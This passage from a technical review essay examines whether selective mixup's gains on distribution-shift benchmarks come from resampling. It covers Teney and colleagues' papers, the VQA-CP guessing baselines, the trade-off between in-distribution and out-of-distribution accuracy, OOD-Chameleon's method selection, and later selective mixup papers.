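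The results on RxRx1 give some support to the invariance explanation. ERM scored 29.9%, vanilla mixup 26.5%, blending within the same class and domain 24.4%, and LISA 31.9%. The domains are 51 experimental batches, so a random partner from the same class will usually come from a different batch. Blending within a class helped only when it could cross domains, as Yao and colleagues would predict, whereas the opposite happened on yearbook.

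The Wild-Time tests appear to have used the same version of LISA, since Yao and colleagues write that it performs well without domain information. Its average accuracy was 83.7% on yearbook, against 79.5% for ERM, and 47.8% on arXiv, against 45.9%. The yearbook scores varied a lot between runs, but if the gains are real, they came from blending. Teney and colleagues use both datasets, among others, to argue for resampling. Their experiments show that resampling can also help on these datasets, but not that it explains the gains others had reported.

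### From "much" to "some"

Teney and colleagues weakened their claim between the 2023 preprint and the version published at ICML, a major machine learning conference. In the preprint's abstract, they attributed "much of the improvements in prior work" to resampling, which they changed to "some of the improvements" in the published abstract. In the preprint's introduction, they wrote that unblended pairs "often" do as well as blended ones and that resampling is probably "the main driver" of the gains. They changed these phrases to "sometimes" and "a cause" in the published introduction.

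The weaker wording fits the evidence better, but the caption of the published paper's first figure still credits resampling with "much" of the improvement.

The published paper also overstates the benefit of blending on CivilComments. Its appendix lists CivilComments among the datasets where blending helps, but the sentence it quotes, about the independent effects of vanilla mixup and resampling, comes from the discussion of MIMIC-Readmission. The mistake probably arose when the two datasets swapped places between versions, since section 4.5 covers MIMIC-Readmission in the preprint and CivilComments in the published paper. The conclusion repeats the claim, although the chart for CivilComments shows that the best criterion performs better without blending.

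## What a gain on a distribution-shift benchmark shows

Teney and colleagues do not think a gain that comes entirely from resampling is enough to call a model more robust. The model does score higher on data that differ from its training data, but much of the gain depends on test sets that happen to be more balanced than the training sets. They call this property accidental and leave open whether selective mixup would help in real use. In the 2023 preprint, they add that nobody can foresee the kind or size of a real shift, so balanced training may not help with the next one.

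### When balance is the goal

It is hardest to call the gain accidental when the score is worst-group accuracy. Teney's later paper with Liangze Jiang, *OOD-Chameleon* (2024), points out that worst-group error does not depend on how common each group is in the test data, so researchers can work on it by looking only at imbalances in the training data. For example, a website might want its toxicity filter to work equally well on comments about every religion, even if few comments mention some of them. Balancing the groups in the training data serves that goal directly, whatever their proportions in the test data.

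On Waterbirds and CivilComments, selective mixup does improve worst-group accuracy, but ordinary resampling achieves the same gain, so the dispute is mostly about what causes it. The gain is evidence only of robustness to changes in the mix of recorded groups. A model that recognizes waterbirds on both land and water may still fail when the background is snow.

The criticism is stronger for yearbook and arXiv, two of the three datasets split by time. Accuracy on them depends on the class proportions in later years, which happened to become more even. (The third, MIMIC-Readmission, uses AUROC, which does not depend on those proportions.) One could still defend balanced training as a precaution, since it limits the damage if the rare class becomes common. But it can also do harm. It helped on the yearbook portraits, while on the arXiv data equal classes overcorrected and accuracy collapsed.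 A good result on one such dataset shows that balancing suited those years, which is weak evidence about whether it will help under the next shift.

Differences in code can also produce apparent gains. Teney and colleagues found duplicated data in one published version of CivilComments and unexplained "magic constants" in the code for LISA. They could not resolve these problems with the original authors, so they reran every baseline in their own code and did not claim state-of-the-art results.

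### Guessing the answers on VQA-CP

Teney raised a similar concern in 2020 about visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. Models can often guess the answer without using the image. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" is "yes".

The makers of VQA-CP (CP stands for "Changing Priors") designed the benchmark to penalize such guessing. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their opening words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to training or test. As a result, answers that are common for a type of question in training are usually rare for it in the test set.

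Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how much a method could gain by exploiting this reversal. Their random baseline ignores the image and draws answers in proportion to their training frequency for that type of question. The inverted baseline draws them in proportion to one divided by that frequency. If 80% of the training answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", the inverted baseline answers "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time.

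They also tested a standard trained model, and a version that always rejects the model's top answer and gives the next one.

| Method | Yes/no, in distribution | Yes/no, VQA-CP test | Number, VQA-CP test | Other, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.1% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Random, inverted | 55.4% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard model | 79.5% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Standard model, top answer rejected | 44.1% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

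Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best earlier scores were 72.8% and 31.1%. It failed on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers to guess. Rejecting the standard model's top answer nearly doubled its yes/no accuracy on the test set, but lowered its in-distribution yes/no accuracy to below chance.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They also measured in-distribution accuracy only after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and a method that inverts frequencies does less harm.

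The criticism also applied to Teney's own work. He had recently published "unshuffling", which divides the training data into groups and looks for a model that works across them. The groups can be based on many features, but grouping by the opening words of the question gave the best VQA-CP score. Those same words had determined how the benchmark was split. The technique might reduce other biases, but VQA-CP could not show whether it did. Teney and his coauthors had acknowledged this problem in the original work, and they had tuned the method on held-out training data instead of the test set.

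Both papers cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The law fits VQA-CP better than selective mixup, because many VQA-CP methods relied on the known construction of the test set, while nobody seems to have designed selective mixup to exploit more balanced test data. Tuning the selection criterion for each dataset could still favour criteria that benefit from that balance without anyone noticing.

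*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends that future benchmarks include several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift, and test the same trained model both in and out of distribution. Reversing the yearbook data was a small step in this direction.

### Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy

Several large studies had reported that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy usually rise together. If they always did, developers could choose the model with the best ID accuracy and expect good OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where one rises as the other falls.

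Their main example was Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour scans. They retrained only the final layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the models that did better in distribution tended to do worse on scans from a new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

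Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. These models had almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, and the plot looked like one from an earlier study that had reported no trade-off.

Spurious correlations can explain the pattern. If an image's background predicts the class in training but misleads at test time, a model that relies more on the background will have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The 2022 paper proves this for linear regression when the shift is large enough. In experiments that included selective mixup, the trade-off also appeared to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. It was clear on Waterbirds and arXiv. Teney and colleagues do not know how common such cases are, but one cannot rule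 them out in advance.

Choosing models by ID accuracy can therefore discard the best ones for shifted data. On arXiv, it would favour models trained on unblended pairs, although those trained on blended pairs were more accurate on later preprints. Yet in the selective mixup paper, Teney and colleagues used ID validation to decide when to stop training on arXiv and the other two datasets split by time. They applied the same rule to every method, but it may have lowered accuracy on shifted data more for some methods than for others.

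Tuning on the OOD test set would have repeated the mistake made with VQA-CP. A separate validation set with its own shift avoids that problem, but performance on it may not predict performance under a different shift. The 2022 paper recommends tracking performance on several distributions instead of relying on a single score.

### Testing a method instead of proposing one

Teney and one of his two coauthors on the selective mixup paper had already helped to develop similar methods. Teney coauthored *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method that pairs examples with the same label but different irrelevant features, or with different labels but similar irrelevant features. These are essentially LISA's two rules, except that SelecMix uses a second model to detect the irrelevant features, while LISA needs recorded domains.

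Hwang and colleagues presented SelecMix as an alternative to methods that resample or augment the data to make exceptions to a spurious correlation more common. By Teney's later argument about LISA, choosing which pairs to mix can itself make those exceptions more common. Jindong Wang coauthored SDMix, which mixes examples across domains to recognize human activities from sensor data, and FIXED, which uses mixup to prepare models for unseen domains.

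Teney and colleagues studied the simplest form of selective mixup and did not test any of these three methods. The simplest form lacks the training objectives that some versions add. In the preprint they wrote that resampling "likely plays a role" in those versions too, but in the published paper they said only that its interaction with the added objectives is unknown.

Reviewers objected that the paper offered no new method. Teney and colleagues replied that the paper was meant to explain a successful family of methods, and that understanding why things work "is the whole point of science". They also pointed to practical results, including a newly identified way that selective mixup can fail and some better combinations of mixing and resampling.

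This answer is good because researchers can use the test with unblended pairs to see when a simpler method is enough, which they could not have learned from another high-scoring variant of mixup. The objection also reflects an incentive that Teney and his coauthors criticized in 2020, when they wrote that publication often depends on top benchmark scores.

### Matching the method to the shift

Reviewers also complained that the paper did not identify a best method. Teney and colleagues answered that there isn't one, because some datasets benefit from mixing, some from resampling and some from both. To help with this choice, Jiang and Teney developed OOD-Chameleon, a system that predicts which training method will suit a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

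OOD-Chameleon chooses among five methods:

- ERM
- GroupDRO
- oversampling, which repeats examples from small groups
- undersampling, which discards examples from large groups
- logit adjustment, which changes the class scores to give small groups a larger margin

Jiang and Teney did not include vanilla or selective mixup. They wanted a short list of methods that had performed well, needed little tuning and worked in different ways. They left other methods for future work because of the computing required.

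To train the system, they resampled existing datasets into hundreds of smaller ones with different sizes and shifts, then trained all five methods on each. They counted a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within five percentage points of the best method's. They then trained a small neural network to predict the suitable methods from a description of each dataset.

The description includes the number of examples and input dimensions, the strength of three kinds of shift, and how easily a model could learn the spurious feature. For instance, the strength of a spurious correlation is the share of training examples in which class and attribute agree. A value of 0.5 means no correlation, and Waterbirds would score 0.95.

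The table shows average worst-group error on new datasets, using ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network) for images and the language model BERT for text. Jiang and Teney trained one selector on datasets made from CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, and also tested it on MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. They trained another on CivilComments and also tested it on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

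| How the method was chosen | CelebA | MetaShift | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 43.1% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Best single method on the selector's training datasets | 51.3% | 42.4% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7% | 39.0% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Best method for each dataset, known in hindsight | 44.9% | 36.4% | 53.7% | 55.9% |

The selector worked on datasets from sources it had not trained on, so it had learned something general about when each method works. A simple decision tree did almost as well on CelebA, with an error of 48.1%. Its rules favoured undersampling for severe shifts with plentiful data, logit adjustment for large shifts with scarce data, and ERM or oversampling for mild shifts.

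The practical gain over a good fixed choice was smaller than the table suggests. Always undersampling gave an error of 49.8% on CelebA and 40.1% on MetaShift, only about one or two points worse than OOD-Chameleon. Many of the models were also poor. These are two-class tasks, so a coin toss would have a worst-group error of about 50%, which is lower than the selector's error on either text dataset. (With a version of BERT already trained on CivilComments, the selector's error on that dataset fell to 20.7%.)

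Jiang and Teney also gave every test set equal numbers of examples from each group. These test sets are suitable for studying worst-group error, but they cannot show how often real shifts make groups more balanced. Jiang and Teney call testing on real-world shifts a crucial next step.

### Have later papers left the pairs unblended?

Papers on new selective mixup methods could easily include the test that Teney and colleagues introduced, but *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, by Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), does not. It studies exams in which a model chooses each student's next question based on their answers so far. Correct answers from weak students and wrong answers from strong ones are rare in the training data. The method blends each of these rare answers with one from a similar student who gets about half the questions right, using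 only pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. It then adds the blends to the original data.

Blending in the rare answers raises their weight, as resampling would. For their main test, Tian and colleagues also gave each student equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the condition in which balancing should help. Their ablation compared blending within one student's answers, between students of the same level, and across levels. All three versions use blending, so the comparison cannot show whether adding the rare answers unblended would work as well.

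Tian and colleagues compare their method with a reweighting baseline, which partly tests whether resampling explains the gain. Their method had higher worst-group accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, but its median lead was only about two percentage points. It led by 13.6 points in one case, so blending may have helped, although the two methods may also have given the rare answers different total weights. They do not cite the work on resampling.

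Rangwani's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2024), summarizes the resampling finding. One chapter covers SelMix, a method that Ramasubramanian, Rangwani and colleagues (2024) published as *Selective Mixup Fine-Tuning for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Objectives*. SelMix estimates how blending each pair of classes would change a chosen measure, such as accuracy on the worst class, and uses the estimates to select pairs. Its design therefore includes changing how often each class appears. An ablation in the thesis replaces one kind of mixup with another, so it does not test the effect of blending itself.

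*SelectMix* (2025), which deals with mislabelled data, comes closer to the missing test. Its ablation varies the strength of blending by changing α in the Beta(α, α) distribution from which the mixing coefficient is drawn. At α = 0.1, about three-quarters of the coefficients are within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so most pairs are barely blended. At α = 1, all coefficients between 0 and 1 are equally likely. On the noisiest labels, accuracy at the end of training was 78.1% with α = 0.1 and 90.2% with α = 1. Blending seems to matter a great deal there, but coping with wrong labels is a different problem from distribution shift.

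Some papers still use the original explanation of LISA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes its selective pairing as a way to make a model rely less on shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) and *AIA²* (2026) attribute better out-of-distribution robustness to its selective mixing.

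Tan and colleagues found no extra benefit from LISA over balanced sampling in their tests, and they report that LISA's gains may come from balancing. But they give mixing within a class as an example of a method that equalizes the classes, when mixing across classes does that.
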